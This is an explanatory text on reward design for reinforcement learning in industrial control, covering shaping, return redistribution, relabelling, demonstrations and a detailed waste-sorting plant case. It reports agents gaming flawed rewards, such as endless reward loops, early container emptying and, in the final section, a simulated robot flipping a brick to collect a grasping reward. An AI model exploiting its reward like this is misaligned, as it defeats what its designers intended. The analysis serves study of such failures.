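*A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (2021) takes a different approach, rewarding each decision with the processing time of the operation just scheduled, minus any idle time that appears on the machines before the next decision. This reward is meant to encourage a tightly packed schedule. As evidence that it serves the real goal of a short makespan, the researchers plotted both during training and found that the reward rose as the makespan fell.

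A correlation like this is weak evidence, because the agent's schedules improve during training and many reasonable rewards would rise as the makespan fell. The plot cannot show whether the reward ranks two good schedules correctly, which is what matters once the agent is close to the optimum.

The reward may match the goal of minimizing makespan more closely than the researchers claim. If the formula counts idle time on every machine until the last job ends, total idle time is again MC − W, where M is the number of machines, C the makespan and W the hours of work. Without discounting, the rewards then add up to W − (MC − W), or 2W − MC, so maximizing the reward is equivalent to minimizing the makespan. The researchers describe the two goals as different but closely related, which would be right if the formula stopped counting a machine's idle time after its last operation.

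Even when the intermediate rewards add up to the exact total, a reward can be assigned to the wrong decision. When the agent schedules several jobs at the same moment, only the last of these decisions receives the penalty for the idle time that follows. Training on returns over several steps reduces this problem.

### How much shaping speeds up learning

The speed-up depends on the potential. A potential that is the same in every state gives the agent no useful information. At the other extreme, the engineers could set each state's potential to the best return still available from it, which in the tray example is 9.70 for an empty tray, then 9.80, 9.90 and 10. Every correct placement would then earn exactly 0 and every removal would lose about 0.2, so the agent could tell a good action from a bad one after a single step. Engineers who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but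 Klassen suggests using a rough estimate of them as the potential.

The original experiments did this on a grid where each step cost 1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the number of steps remaining. A second task, closer to a production process with several stages, required the agent to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Its potential was

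Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to go directly to the goal. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. Klassen concludes from these tests that potentials can help people find useful hints in practice, although a small grid is much simpler than a plant.

*Q-learning* and similar algorithms keep an estimate of the return for each action in each state and update it after every step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping terms leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the starting estimates. Shaping can therefore help such an agent learn faster, but if the potential is misleading, the agent starts with bad estimates and has to correct them through experience.

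Shaping may help less with algorithms that evaluate an action by the full return that follows it. The shaping terms cancel in that return too, leaving the original return minus the potential of the state where the agent acted. That potential is the same for every action in the state, so subtracting it does not help distinguish better actions from worse ones. At best it reduces noise, which PPO already does by subtracting a learned prediction of the return. However, PPO usually gives more weight to rewards that come soon after an action, so shaping can still help, especially early in training when PPO's predictions are poor.

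In an extreme case described by Grześ, an algorithm called R-max learns a model of the plant and calculates the best policy from it. Shaping doesn't change that policy, so even a very informative potential has no effect in states the algorithm has already modeled. The potential helps only by indicating which unexplored states look promising.

Better algorithms can also make shaping unnecessary. About twenty years after the circling-bicycle experiment, other researchers trained a single agent without shaping to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target.

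### Why engineers still use other hints

Many engineers still reward progress without using potentials. For example, *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines step-by-step guidance with a final evaluation of the schedule, and its agents produced shorter schedules than the rule-based methods tested. On the waste line, the agent also receives its reward for a container's fill level directly, without a potential.

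One reason is that some extra terms are meant to change the best policy rather than serve as hints. For example, a penalty for rough movement is included because the operators want a gentler robot. If the engineers turned this penalty into a potential, it would no longer affect the best policy.

Direct rewards are also simpler to write, and they continue for as long as the agent stays in a good state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts the two methods for a robot tracking a target. A direct reward depends on how well the robot is tracking at each moment, while a potential-based reward depends on how much its tracking improves. Once the robot is tracking well, the potential-based reward is almost zero, and a small deduction for staying at a high potential may look like a penalty to someone reading the training log.

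An agent rewarded directly for an intermediate step may collect that reward instead of finishing the task. In the assembly experiments by Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, a robot could in principle earn up to 7.5 for holding a part correctly and 1 for fitting it. If the researchers had given the same intermediate rewards as changes in potential, holding the part would have earned nothing overall.

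Engineers can also keep a direct reward small enough to be safe, but the safe size depends on the discount factor. With three parts in the tray and a hint of h per part, finishing earns 10 + h. Taking a part out and putting it back forever earns γh / (1 − γ²), or about 50h when γ is 0.99, so finishing remains the best choice for any hint below about 0.2. If the engineers later raise the discount factor to 0.999 to give late rewards more weight, the endless loop earns about 500h and the limit falls to 0.02. A hint of 0.1 that had worked well would then make the endless loop the robot's best policy, even though the reward formula had not changed.

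## Assigning a late reward to earlier decisions

A hand-written potential helps only if the engineers already know which states are promising. Often they know only how the finished batch turned out. In that case, they can keep the late reward as the goal and use records of completed episodes to estimate which earlier steps contributed to it.

### Rewarding changes in a forecast

*Return redistribution* moves a reward from the end of an episode to the steps that seem to have led to it. The best-known version is *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which trains a second neural network on completed episodes to predict the final return at each step from everything that has happened so far. Each step's new reward is the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it.

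Suppose a chemical batch goes through four steps and receives its only reward, 5, at inspection. The reward forecast starts at 0 by convention.

| Step | Forecast after the step | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mix the ingredients | 6 | 6 |
| Heat gradually | 9 | 3 |
| Cut the holding time short | 4 | −5 |
| Cool | 4 | 0 |
| Inspection (actual value 5) | none | 1 |

The new rewards add up to 5, like the original one, but now the agent gets a penalty right after its mistake. (Most of the 6 for mixing is what an average batch earns, and any way of mixing would receive that part.)

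The reward at inspection corrects the forecast's remaining error. If the forecasts were perfect, this correction would average zero, and so would the rewards still to come after any step. The agent could then judge an action by the average reward that immediately follows it.

The forecasting network is an LSTM, which keeps a memory as it processes a sequence. An ordinary network makes a fresh forecast at every step, and each small error becomes a spurious reward or penalty. An LSTM's memory changes little unless something important happens, so most of its errors cancel when each forecast is subtracted from the next. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also give the network the changes between states rather than the states alone. Otherwise it could predict the batch's quality from the last state without using the actions that produced it.

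### When the best policy stays the same

Redistributing the reward preserves the best policies if the new rewards in every episode add up to the original return. The proof covers tasks that end and have a discount factor of 1. Bad forecasts slow learning but don't change the best policies, because the final correction restores the total.

Under these conditions, the example is also a case of potential-based shaping, with the forecast as the potential. The potential drops to zero at the end, so the inspection step earns 5 + 0 − 4 = 1. But here a network learns the potential from data, and the potential can depend on the whole history of the batch.

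Discounting breaks the guarantee. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the new rewards add up to 6 + 2.7 − 4.05 + 0 + 0.66, or about 5.31. Another batch might be forecast after mixing to be worth 5.2, and that forecast might never change and prove correct. Its return would be only 5.2, so the agent would prefer the first batch even though it is worth less. Engineers can fix this by multiplying any reward they move *k* steps earlier by γᵏ. The reward for mixing then becomes 6 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.94, and the more valuable batch ranks first again.

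In tests on 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning on 32 and raised the final score on 29. The gains were clearest in games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the extra network may not be worth training when rewards are prompt, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

### A data centre that follows the power grid

Industrial tests of return redistribution appear to be scarce, even in 2025 and 2026. One exception, *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (Sun and Ding, 2026), simulates a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors that answer requests to language models. To help stabilise the power grid, the centre must match its power use to a target that changes every 2 seconds. The agents schedule work every 50 milliseconds, so 40 decisions share one reward for how closely the average power matched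 the target.

A network takes the 40 states and actions in an interval, along with the interval's total reward, and divides that reward among the steps. This raised the mean score from 0.799 to 0.926 under a formula based on the rules of PJM, a US grid operator. The lowest five-minute score rose from 0.739 to 0.910, where PJM's qualification tests require 0.75. Dividing each reward equally among the steps also improved tracking, but more requests missed their deadlines. The learned division performed better than both equal division and a version of RUDDER.

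It is not clear why. The training objective measures only whether the discounted step rewards add up to the interval's total. The network receives that total as an input, so it could satisfy the objective by dividing the total almost equally among the steps. The step rewards also match the total only approximately, and no final correction makes up the difference, so the guarantee about the best policy is approximate too.

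A hand-written potential may be simpler where engineers know the production stages well. *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads in Industrial Microgrids* (2026) uses one in a plant where early-stage work affects the number of finished batches only after several later stages.

### Learning rewards from old episodes

ARES, an attention-based method by Holmes and Chi, drops the requirement that the new rewards add up to the original return. It trains a transformer, a neural network that assigns each part of a sequence a weight called *attention*, to predict an episode's return from all its states and actions. ARES then repeats the prediction once for each step, with the final attention weights of all other steps set to zero, and uses the result as that step's reward. While the agent trains, it receives the stored reward for the recorded state and action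 most similar to its own.

Holmes and Chi tested ARES on eight simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making simple robots walk. They withheld all rewards until the end of each episode. They tested some tasks with two learning algorithms, giving 13 settings in total, with ten training runs for each kind of record. ARES rewards based on records of agents taking random actions beat the late reward in seven settings, did about as well in four and did worse in two. Some of these records contained only 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

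Using the training histories of agents that had become skilled, ARES performed strongly in ten settings, not far behind agents that received the original immediate rewards. The skilled agents had almost certainly learned from immediate rewards, because in almost all the tasks, agents that received only the late reward barely improved. A plant with only a late reward might therefore have trouble producing such histories, though records from experienced operators might serve instead.

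ARES seems best suited to batch processes with an archive of actions and final quality scores, though none of its eight test tasks was industrial. The returns in those tasks were also sums of hidden step rewards. If one bad step can ruin a batch, the batch's quality isn't a sum of this kind and may be harder to divide among the steps.

### Credit for the wrong step

A learned reward can credit a step that is common in successful episodes but didn't cause the success. Suppose operators hold a batch longer when the raw material looks good, and no sensor measures the material. In the records, long holds then precede good results, so the learned reward may favor long holds. An agent trained on this reward would hold every batch longer, which wastes time without improving the product.

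RUDDER might give a long hold 3 points too many and subtract them later at the inspection, a correction that ARES does not make. RUDDER's total would be right, but an agent that judges actions only by the next reward, as in one version of RUDDER, would not connect the correction to the hold.

A misplaced reward can also create an endless loop like the one in the tray example. Holmes and Chi changed a simple navigation task so that reaching the goal earned 100 points. A shaping method could then mistakenly give a positive reward to another state, and the agent would keep returning to that state. In their experiments, methods based on LSTMs had this problem.

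*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) proposes crediting actions for their causal effects, so an action gets no credit if changing it would not have affected the return. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tests a related idea on a simulated watch-repair business, where the first decision determines a return that arrives 50 steps later. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, and credits only decisions that control some part of the state. It learned to decide correctly about 95% of the time after an average of 1,532 episodes, compared with 3,327 for Selvakumar's version of RUDDER. The task had only two actions and a small, fully observable state, so the counting would be much harder in a plant with hundreds of noisy sensors.

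If an action's reward looks wrong, engineers with a simulator can test whether the action affected the final result. They can restart many episodes from the same state, change only that action and compare the results. If the results don't differ on average, the action should not have been rewarded.

### Learning from the goal a failed episode reached

A temperature controller that aims for 80 °C and settles at 76 °C has failed, but its actions show how to reach 76 °C. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses such failures by storing each episode with its original goal and again with a goal that it reached. The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching 76 °C can help it reach 80 °C.

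In one test, an agent had to flip switches one at a time until they matched a target pattern, and its reward changed only when all of them matched. An ordinary agent could solve the task with up to 13 switches, while an agent that used relabelling could solve it with up to 50.

A program must be able to determine which goal a recorded state satisfies. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) adds that the standard method assumes each goal is either reached or not. The learning algorithm must also be able to use experience collected while pursuing a different goal, which SAC and TD3 can do but standard PPO cannot. These conditions suit positioning tasks and controllers with changing set values, but not a scheduler that has to minimise the makespan, because it has no target state to replace.

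*RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) applied relabelling to a simulated factory cell where up to eight robot arms share as many as 40 target positions. After a failed episode, a program copies the episode and moves some of the targets onto paths the arms actually took. This worked about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward, so the researchers used relabelling alone. Four real arms later carried out plans from a policy trained in the same way.

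Relabelling can also credit actions for outcomes that were due to chance. If a sudden draught cools the tank to 76 °C, the relabelled episode makes the controller's actions look like a good way to reach that temperature. The more the outcome depends on chance, the more the agent may overestimate how well such actions work.

### Starting from demonstrations

An agent that begins by copying a competent operator can reach a late reward from the start. On the eleven-container waste line, an agent choosing at random almost never leaves a slow container alone long enough to collect the reward. An agent that begins by copying a rule that waits for the ideal volume would often collect it, and could then improve on the rule.

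Starting training episodes from even one recorded state can help. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train a simulated robot to pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. Training succeeded when they started half of the episodes from a single recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that they did not need the recorded state if some of the targets were on the table.

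Process plants often have years of records that an agent can learn from. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes an agent that controlled acidity in open photobioreactors, tanks for growing microorganisms with light. It first learned from the behaviour of a PID controller, then kept learning each day in the working plant, where it followed its target more closely with less control effort. Other researchers trained agents on records from an industrial distillation column and a steel rolling mill. The survey presents these studies mainly as ways to avoid risky or expensive exploration, so they don't show how much demonstrations help with delayed rewards.

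Old records also have gaps. If operators never opened a valve fully, the records can't correct an agent that overestimates the benefit of doing so. *Conservative Q-learning* lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records. This makes the agent more cautious, but may keep it from finding a better way to run the plant.

### Making fewer decisions

Engineers can also reduce the number of steps between a decision and its reward by having the agent decide less often. If the waste-line agent chose an action every ten minutes instead of every minute, a reward five hours away would be 30 steps away instead of 300. An agent acting at random would also be far more likely to leave the container alone for those five hours.

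The discount factor has to change too. A factor of 0.99 per minute is equivalent to about 0.904 per ten minutes. If the engineers left it at 0.99 per step, a reward five hours away would count at 74% of its full value instead of 5%. That might help the agent learn, but it would also give later hours more weight than the engineers had specified.

Longer steps suit slow processes in which little can go wrong between decisions. But on the waste line, a container could overflow during the ten minutes. The data centre receives about 10,000 requests per second, so it can't wait 2 seconds between scheduling decisions.

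Another option is to have the agent decide only when something happens, such as a press becoming free. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) does this for chip factories and combines an immediate reward for each event with a delayed one for the whole factory. Because events come at irregular intervals, the discount should depend on the time between them, for example 0.99³ after three minutes and 0.99⁴⁵ after 45. With the same discount for every event, the agent could prefer a slower way of earning a reward because it involves fewer events.

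## A worked case: sorting and pressing in a waste plant

The waste plant from the first section has most of the difficulties described since, including waits of up to 300 one-minute steps for the slowest containers and a shortage of presses. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum have trained agents on simulations of this plant since 2023. They published most of their reward formulas, so readers can often check whether an agent that ran the plant badly was following its reward or had failed to learn from it.

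### A reward for each emptying

In ContainerGym, the group's first simulator of the plant, Pendyala and colleagues let a container have several good volumes, each a multiple of the bale size. The reward for emptying it is a sum of bell curves, one centered on each good volume. The curve at the best volume peaks at 1, and the others peak lower. The agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for trying to empty a container when no press is free, and a penalty of 1 for an overflow, which also ends the episode.

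When a container overflows, the agent loses much more reward from the episode ending than from the overflow penalty, which one perfect emptying offsets. With eleven containers, two presses and two-minute steps, the best PPO agent collected a total reward of about 54 over 600 steps, or 0.09 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the software's default, losing all later rewards is equivalent to a penalty of about 9.

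In a version with five containers, two presses and one-minute steps, the best PPO agent emptied the two slowest containers too early. It emptied one of them within about 3 units of the third-best volume more than 90% of the time. When the researchers trained agents with two-minute steps, the emptyings moved towards the best volume.

Longer steps make a late reward easier to find, but they also change which policy is best if the discount factor per step stays the same. Suppose a container reaches its third-best volume after 100 minutes and its best volume after 300. With one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, always emptying at the third-best volume gives a higher return than waiting if the reward there is more than 0.09 times the reward at the best volume. With two-minute steps, the threshold rises to 0.19. Even without discounting, anything above one third is enough, because the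 agent can empty the container three times in the time one full load takes. An agent that prefers small loads may therefore be following this reward correctly.

The researchers also tried giving every container its own press. They consider the best policy in this setup to be emptying each container at its best volume, which none of the three algorithms they tested learned to do. That policy maximises the reward per emptying, but it maximises the return only if the lower curves are low enough. Better evidence that PPO failed to learn is that many of its emptyings earned a negative reward, because it emptied slow containers far from any good volume. Waiting would have earned 0 and kept a better reward possible. A simple rule that emptied the first container within 1 unit of its ideal volume rarely earned a negative reward, and it emptied a container in 17.4% of steps, compared with more than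 30% for PPO.

When presses were scarce, none of the learned policies emptied a container early to avoid a queue later.

### Four reward terms

In their 2024 curriculum study, Pendyala and colleagues redesigned the reward for a plant with eleven containers and two presses. Each container now had a single ideal volume, written v* below. The new reward had four parts, which the agent received at different stages of training:

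| Term | When it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Emptying a container | −0.1 + 1.1 × exp(−(v − v*)² / 2w²) |
| Fill level | Every step, for each container the agent is not emptying | 1 − √((v* − v) / v*) up to v*, −0.1 above it |
| Overflow | Every step | +0.2 normally, −30 if a container exceeds 40 units |
| Precision | Emptying a container | +1 within 0.5 units of v*, −0.1 otherwise |

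Here v is the container's volume and w is the width of the bell. The bell formula uses ContainerGym's height of 1 and penalty of 0.1. A wide bell helps an untrained agent, because even a badly timed emptying earns some reward, but its flat top gives the agent little reason to be exact. With w = 4, emptying a container one unit away from its ideal volume lowers the reward by only about 0.03, compared with 1.1 under the precision term.

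The fill-level term deals with the five-hour wait by giving the agent a growing reward as each container approaches its ideal volume.

If a container fills steadily over 300 steps, this term adds about 100 to the total reward, because 1 − √(1 − x) averages one third as x goes from 0 to 1. Emptying the container perfectly at the end adds at most 1, and the overflow penalty is only 30.

A reward for fullness is not a potential-based hint, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged. In this case, though, it favours the right volume. If the agent empties the container at 80% of its ideal volume, it collects

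300 × [0.8 − ⅔ × (1 − 0.2^1.5)] ≈ 58

over 240 steps. At the full cycle's average of one third per step, it would have collected 80 in the same time. Above the ideal volume the term turns negative, so the agent also has a reason not to wait too long. Unlike the robot with the tray, it can't collect the reward by repeating a quick loop, because only the inflow of waste fills a container.

These sums ignore discounting and assume equal weights for the terms. Pendyala and colleagues do not publish the weights. They also used the fill-level term only in the first phase of training, in episodes of 25 half-minute steps. A five-hour container gains about 4% of its ideal volume in that time, so no agent received the 100. The fill-level term could still dominate a short episode. If a slow container starts 4% below its ideal volume and the agent leaves it alone, the agent earns about 22 by the end,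 again with equal weights.

### Five phases of training

*Curriculum learning* trains an agent on easy versions of a task before the full one. Because training from scratch on all the plant's goals had failed, the researchers changed both the simulated plant and the reward over five phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Simulated plant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | Steady inflow, one press per container, 25 steps of 30 seconds | Bell curve, fill level and overflow |
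| 2 | 1 million | As in phase 1 | Precision |
| 3 | 1 million | As in phase 1 | Precision, with a small penalty for every emptying |
| 4 | 0.5 million | Random inflow, two presses, up to 600 steps of 60 seconds | Precision, policy frozen |
| 5 | 0.5 million | As in phase 4 | Precision |

Phase 1 starts with most of the containers nearly full, so that 8 to 11 emptyings in each episode earn a positive reward. The agent can learn within 25 steps to empty a container near its ideal volume and otherwise wait, without first having to last through five hours of random actions. Since the policy takes the current volumes as input, what it learns about a nearly full container still applies when that container has taken hours to fill.

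In phase 2, the agents learn more exact timing. Phase 3 discourages unnecessary emptying, because the agents had been emptying containers too early and too often to collect more reward. Each emptying occupies a press and uses energy, and the earlier reward terms penalized neither.

A wide bell curve can encourage emptying early. Suppose the ideal volume is 20 and w is 8. Emptying at 16.5 earns 0.90 instead of 1, but the container gets there in 17.5% less time, so the reward per hour is about 9% higher. The other terms discourage emptying early. The precision reward subtracts 0.1 for emptying at 16.5, and with equal weights the fill-level reward would also make waiting better. If the agents earned more by emptying early, the fill-level term must have had a low weight. Otherwise, they had not yet learned the best policy for their reward. In either case, the lack of a penalty for press use was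 a flaw in the specification, and phase 3 corrected it by adding one.

Phase 4 introduces random inflow and a shortage of presses. PPO trains two neural networks, one that chooses actions (the policy) and one that predicts the return. The predictor trained in the easy plant is wrong in the realistic one, and updating the policy from its predictions could undo good behavior the agent had already learned. The researchers therefore froze the policy and retrained only the predictor. In phase 5 they let the policy change again, but kept each change small.

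The study's table of phases lists only the precision reward for the last two phases. If the table is complete, the overflow penalty of 30 had been removed by the time the agent had to share presses, and only the loss of later rewards discouraged it from letting a container overflow. But the precision reward is described as "added" in phase 2, which could mean that the earlier terms stayed in place.

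### Fuller loads and a few overflows

Pendyala and colleagues compared the staged agent with a plain PPO agent and a set of hand-written rules close to the plant's current control method. The rules empty each container at its ideal volume if a press is free, and treat 37 units as an emergency. They do not account for whether several containers will soon need the same press.

| Controller | Emptyings | Average deviation from ideal volume | Emptyings above 40 units |
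|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO agent | 62 | 15.16 | 27.11% |
| Hand-written rules | 62 | 4.47 | 0% |
| Staged agent | 56 | 3.55 | 1.7% |

The deviations are probably percentages, like the study's figures for individual containers. The staged agent was the most accurate and emptied containers the fewest times, so its loads were larger. It used the presses 12% less than the rules did and 24% less than the plain agent.

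The staged agent's safety record is weaker than the study suggests. The abstract describes "near-zero safety violations", but 1.7% of 56 emptyings is about one overflow per ten-hour test run. (The counts are evidently per run, since eleven containers need dozens of emptyings in ten hours.) The rules had no overflows, and operators would be unlikely to accept a shutdown every ten hours in return for using the presses 12% less. Adding the rules' emergency limit of 37 units to the learned policy might have prevented most of the agent's overflows with little loss of performance, but the study does not report such a test.

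The comparison with the plain agent also overstates what staging achieved. The plain agent trained only on the bell-curve reward, so the two agents differ in reward as well as in training. The staged agent also had an action mask during testing, and it is unclear whether the plain agent had one.

The results for both agents come from the best of 15 training runs. In the earlier ContainerGym tests, the best run sometimes scored far above the median. With eleven containers, two presses and two-minute steps, the best agent trained with the DQN algorithm scored 72, while the median one scored 24. The gap was smaller for PPO, whose best agent scored 54 and median agent 50. A plant could train 15 agents and keep the best, but it would need a reliable way to identify that agent before letting it control the presses.

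### Larger loads or more frequent ones

Pendyala and Glasmachers (2025), in *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning*, addressed the queues that the earlier agents had not anticipated. They simulated 7 to 12 containers sharing one press. Each container had two good volumes at which to empty it, one at about 60 to 75% of its capacity and the other at about 30 to 40%. The larger volume makes better use of the press, and the smaller one is a fallback when waiting for the larger could cause a queue.

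Plain PPO never waited for the larger volume in any version with 7 to 11 containers, and no result is given for 12. In the tests it emptied each container about 30 times, compared with about 20 for an agent trained in three phases. The first phase of that training used a reward with a single bell-shaped curve centred on the larger volume, and the second introduced a curve centred on the smaller volume. In the third phase, the agent earned 1 for emptying a container within 1 unit of either volume and 0 otherwise.

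Pendyala and Glasmachers attribute the plain agent's small loads to short-sightedness, but the reward may also have encouraged them. The plain agent trained on the version of the reward with two bell-shaped peaks, one at each good volume. Suppose those volumes are 14 and 28 units, and a load earns 0.6 at the smaller volume and 1 at the larger. Two small loads then earn 1.2 in the time that one large load earns 1. As long as the press has time to spare, small loads are the best policy whenever the peak at the smaller volume is more than half as high as the peak at the larger one. The study does not give the heights. Scoring a rule that always waits for the larger volume with the same formula would show whether the agent or the reward was responsible for the small loads.

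This flaw is clearer in the last phase, where the reward is the same for 14 units as for 28. The staged agent still waited for the larger volume in most cases. The researchers had limited how much the policy could change in that phase, which may have preserved this good behavior even though the reward no longer supported it. With more training or a looser limit, the agent might have switched to small loads.

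The staged agent still didn't anticipate queues, so the researchers added a separate program to predict them. They simulated pairs of containers two million times and trained a classifier to estimate the chance that both would need the press at once. The program overrode the agent only when it chose to wait while a nearly full container was at high risk of such a conflict, and emptied that container instead.

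With seven containers, this reduced the number of steps in which containers were queuing near their ideal volumes from 72 to 22 in a 600-step run, or from 82 to 34 for the median agent. The plant processed at least as much material. With twelve containers, the median fell only from 196 to 176. Pendyala and Glasmachers suggest that a plant this crowded may need another press.

The overrides also had a drawback in the seven-container plant, where they raised the number of emptyings per container from 20.0 to 25.6. The best staged agent had used the larger volume about 46 times as often as the smaller one, but with the predictor it used the two equally often. This is surprising because the plant was the least crowded, so queues should have been easiest to avoid there. The researchers chose the risk threshold separately for each plant to make results consistent between runs, and the one for seven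 containers may have been too cautious. They do not report how much energy the extra emptyings used.

### One agent or two

The plant also has to sort the material before it reaches the containers. *SortingEnv* (Maus, Zengeler and Glasmachers, 2025) simulates that stage on its own. In October 2025, Maus and colleagues combined SortingEnv with a version of ContainerGym to form the five-container line from the first section, and compared one agent that ran the whole line with two specialised agents.

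The sorting agent's dense purity reward passes through a tanh function, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1 and flattens for large inputs. Changes in purity therefore affect the reward most near the threshold and very little far above or below it.

The agent receives a small reward at every step and a larger one when it starts a press. The larger reward is highest for a whole number of bales and lowest for a load such as 1.5 bales, with a bonus for several bales at once. The per-step reward increases with the overall fill level. Maus and colleagues say that this encourages throughput, but it measures how much material is in the containers rather than how much the presses process, so on its own it would favour never pressing anything.

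The single agent receives the unweighted sum of the two rewards. The two goals still count unequally, because purity can contribute up to 200 over a 200-step episode, while the agent earns the pressing reward only when it starts a press. Because pressing an impure container removes its contents from the purity score, the sum also gives the single agent an incentive to press badly sorted material early, which the separate pressing agent doesn't have. The study doesn't report whether the single agent did this.

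Maus and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 100,000 steps and tested it on ten new sequences of incoming material. Without an action mask, every learned controller scored well below zero, though better than random choices. The pair of specialists did best, and the single agent did worse than a sorting agent combined with a hand-written pressing rule. With a mask, all the learned controllers improved greatly. The pair and the single agent both earned positive rewards, and the single agent earned slightly more.

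Hand-written rules beat every learned controller in both experiments. One rule chose the sorting mode that suited the most common material on the belt, and the other sent the fullest container to a press as soon as a press was free. Since the rules earned more under the same reward formula, the controllers' weaker results were a failure of learning, though the formula may have flaws too.

Much of the failure seems to come from sorting, which had the denser reward and only two actions. Without the mask, the sorting agent scored far below zero even when the hand-written rule controlled the presses. Replacing the sorting agent with the sorting rule was enough to produce a high positive score. Replacing the pressing rule with the learned pressing agent raised the score slightly, so pressing was not the main problem.

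This also makes the effect of masking harder to judge. Both sorting modes are always allowed, so a mask removes none of the sorting agent's choices. Yet the sorting agent paired with the pressing rule also improved in the masked experiment. Some of the improvement credited to masking therefore probably had another cause, perhaps chance differences between training runs.

Maus and colleagues trained every agent with the same random seed, 42, so their results don't show how much an agent's score would change with another training run. The ten test sequences show only how much a trained agent's score varies with the incoming material. Training was also short, at 100,000 steps, or 500 full episodes of 200 steps each. The ContainerGym agents trained for 2 to 5 million steps and the five-phase agent for 4.5 million. Longer training might have let the agents outperform the rules. The researchers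 add that the simulation leaves out sensor noise and that their rules may suit it unusually well.

### The same reward with a better start

If an agent fails because it can't find a good policy, showing it good behaviour should help even when the reward stays the same. Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) tested this on the sorting task in *Leveraging Genetic Algorithms for Efficient Demonstration Generation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They produced the demonstrations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best solutions so far. PPO agents that started from these demonstrations earned more reward than agents that started from scratch.

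A later version of the task gives more detail. In Maus, Frank and Glasmachers (2026), *Evolutionary Warm-Starts for Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Continuous Control*, the agent decides how much mixed material to feed into the sorting machine at each step. A heavier load makes the sorting less accurate. The reward is

r = 0.25 × (2q/q_max − 1) + f(p_A) + f(p_B)

where q is the quantity fed in, q_max is the maximum, and p_A and p_B are the purities of two sorted materials. If a material's purity p is below its threshold θ, then f(p) = −10 + 10.25 p/θ. At the threshold f is 0.25, and above it f falls gradually to zero, since extra purity is of little use.

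To produce demonstrations, a search program called CMA-ES adjusted whole sequences of 100 actions, with full knowledge of the material that would arrive. A real controller can't have that knowledge, but an agent can copy the resulting behaviour and then continue training normally. The mean scores over 20 test runs were:

| Controller | Mean total reward |
|---|---|
| Constant feed at 100% | −163.2 |
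| PPO from scratch, end of training | −142.0 |
| Random feed | −92.5 |
| Hand-written rule | −46.2 |
| Constant feed at 50% | −46.0 |
| PPO from scratch, best version during training | −42.5 |
| Constant feed at 10% | −30.0 |
| PPO after demonstrations, end of training | −14.9 |
| Search with full knowledge of the future | −8.8 |

PPO trained from scratch could have learned to keep the feed at 10%, which requires no reaction to the plant, but even its best version did worse than that. By the end of training it did worse than random feeding, although Maus and colleagues describe standard PPO as better than the random baseline. The agent that began with demonstrations scored −14.9 with the same reward, network and training algorithm, so the poor results from scratch were a failure of learning. They also show why engineers should save versions of an agent during training, since the best version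 from scratch scored −42.5 and the final one scored −142.

The formula may also favor running the line too slowly. Moving from no feed to the maximum raises the quantity term by only 0.5 per step. If the purity of one material then falls from its threshold to 5% below it, the reward drops by about 0.51, which cancels the gain. This explains why a line running constantly at 10% can outscore one running at 50%. The trade-off may be right if buyers reject impure material, but a plant that has to process a fixed amount of waste each day could not run so slowly. Maus and colleagues report only total rewards, so readers cannot tell from the score of −14.9 how much waste the better agent sorted.

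## Recorded cases of unintended operation

Most accounts of agents earning reward in unwanted ways give far less detail than the waste-plant studies, and some consist of only a sentence and a video clip. Retellings have changed even the best-known case from robotics.

### The robot that flipped a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, so an agent rewarded only for success learned nothing. The researchers therefore rewarded the stages along the way:

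| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers positioned around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues assumed that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. In one version, however, the agent flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward without grasping it. They explain that the formula used "the wrong reference point on the brick".

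*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) made the case famous. It described the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is upside down. Krakovna later corrected this in a comment under the piece, explaining that the agent received a fixed reward once the bottom face was above 3 cm and nothing extra for going higher. If the reward had kept rising with height, stacking the brick upside down on the other one would have earned more reward than flipping it on the table.

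Popov and colleagues mention two other failures. In one, the agent learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

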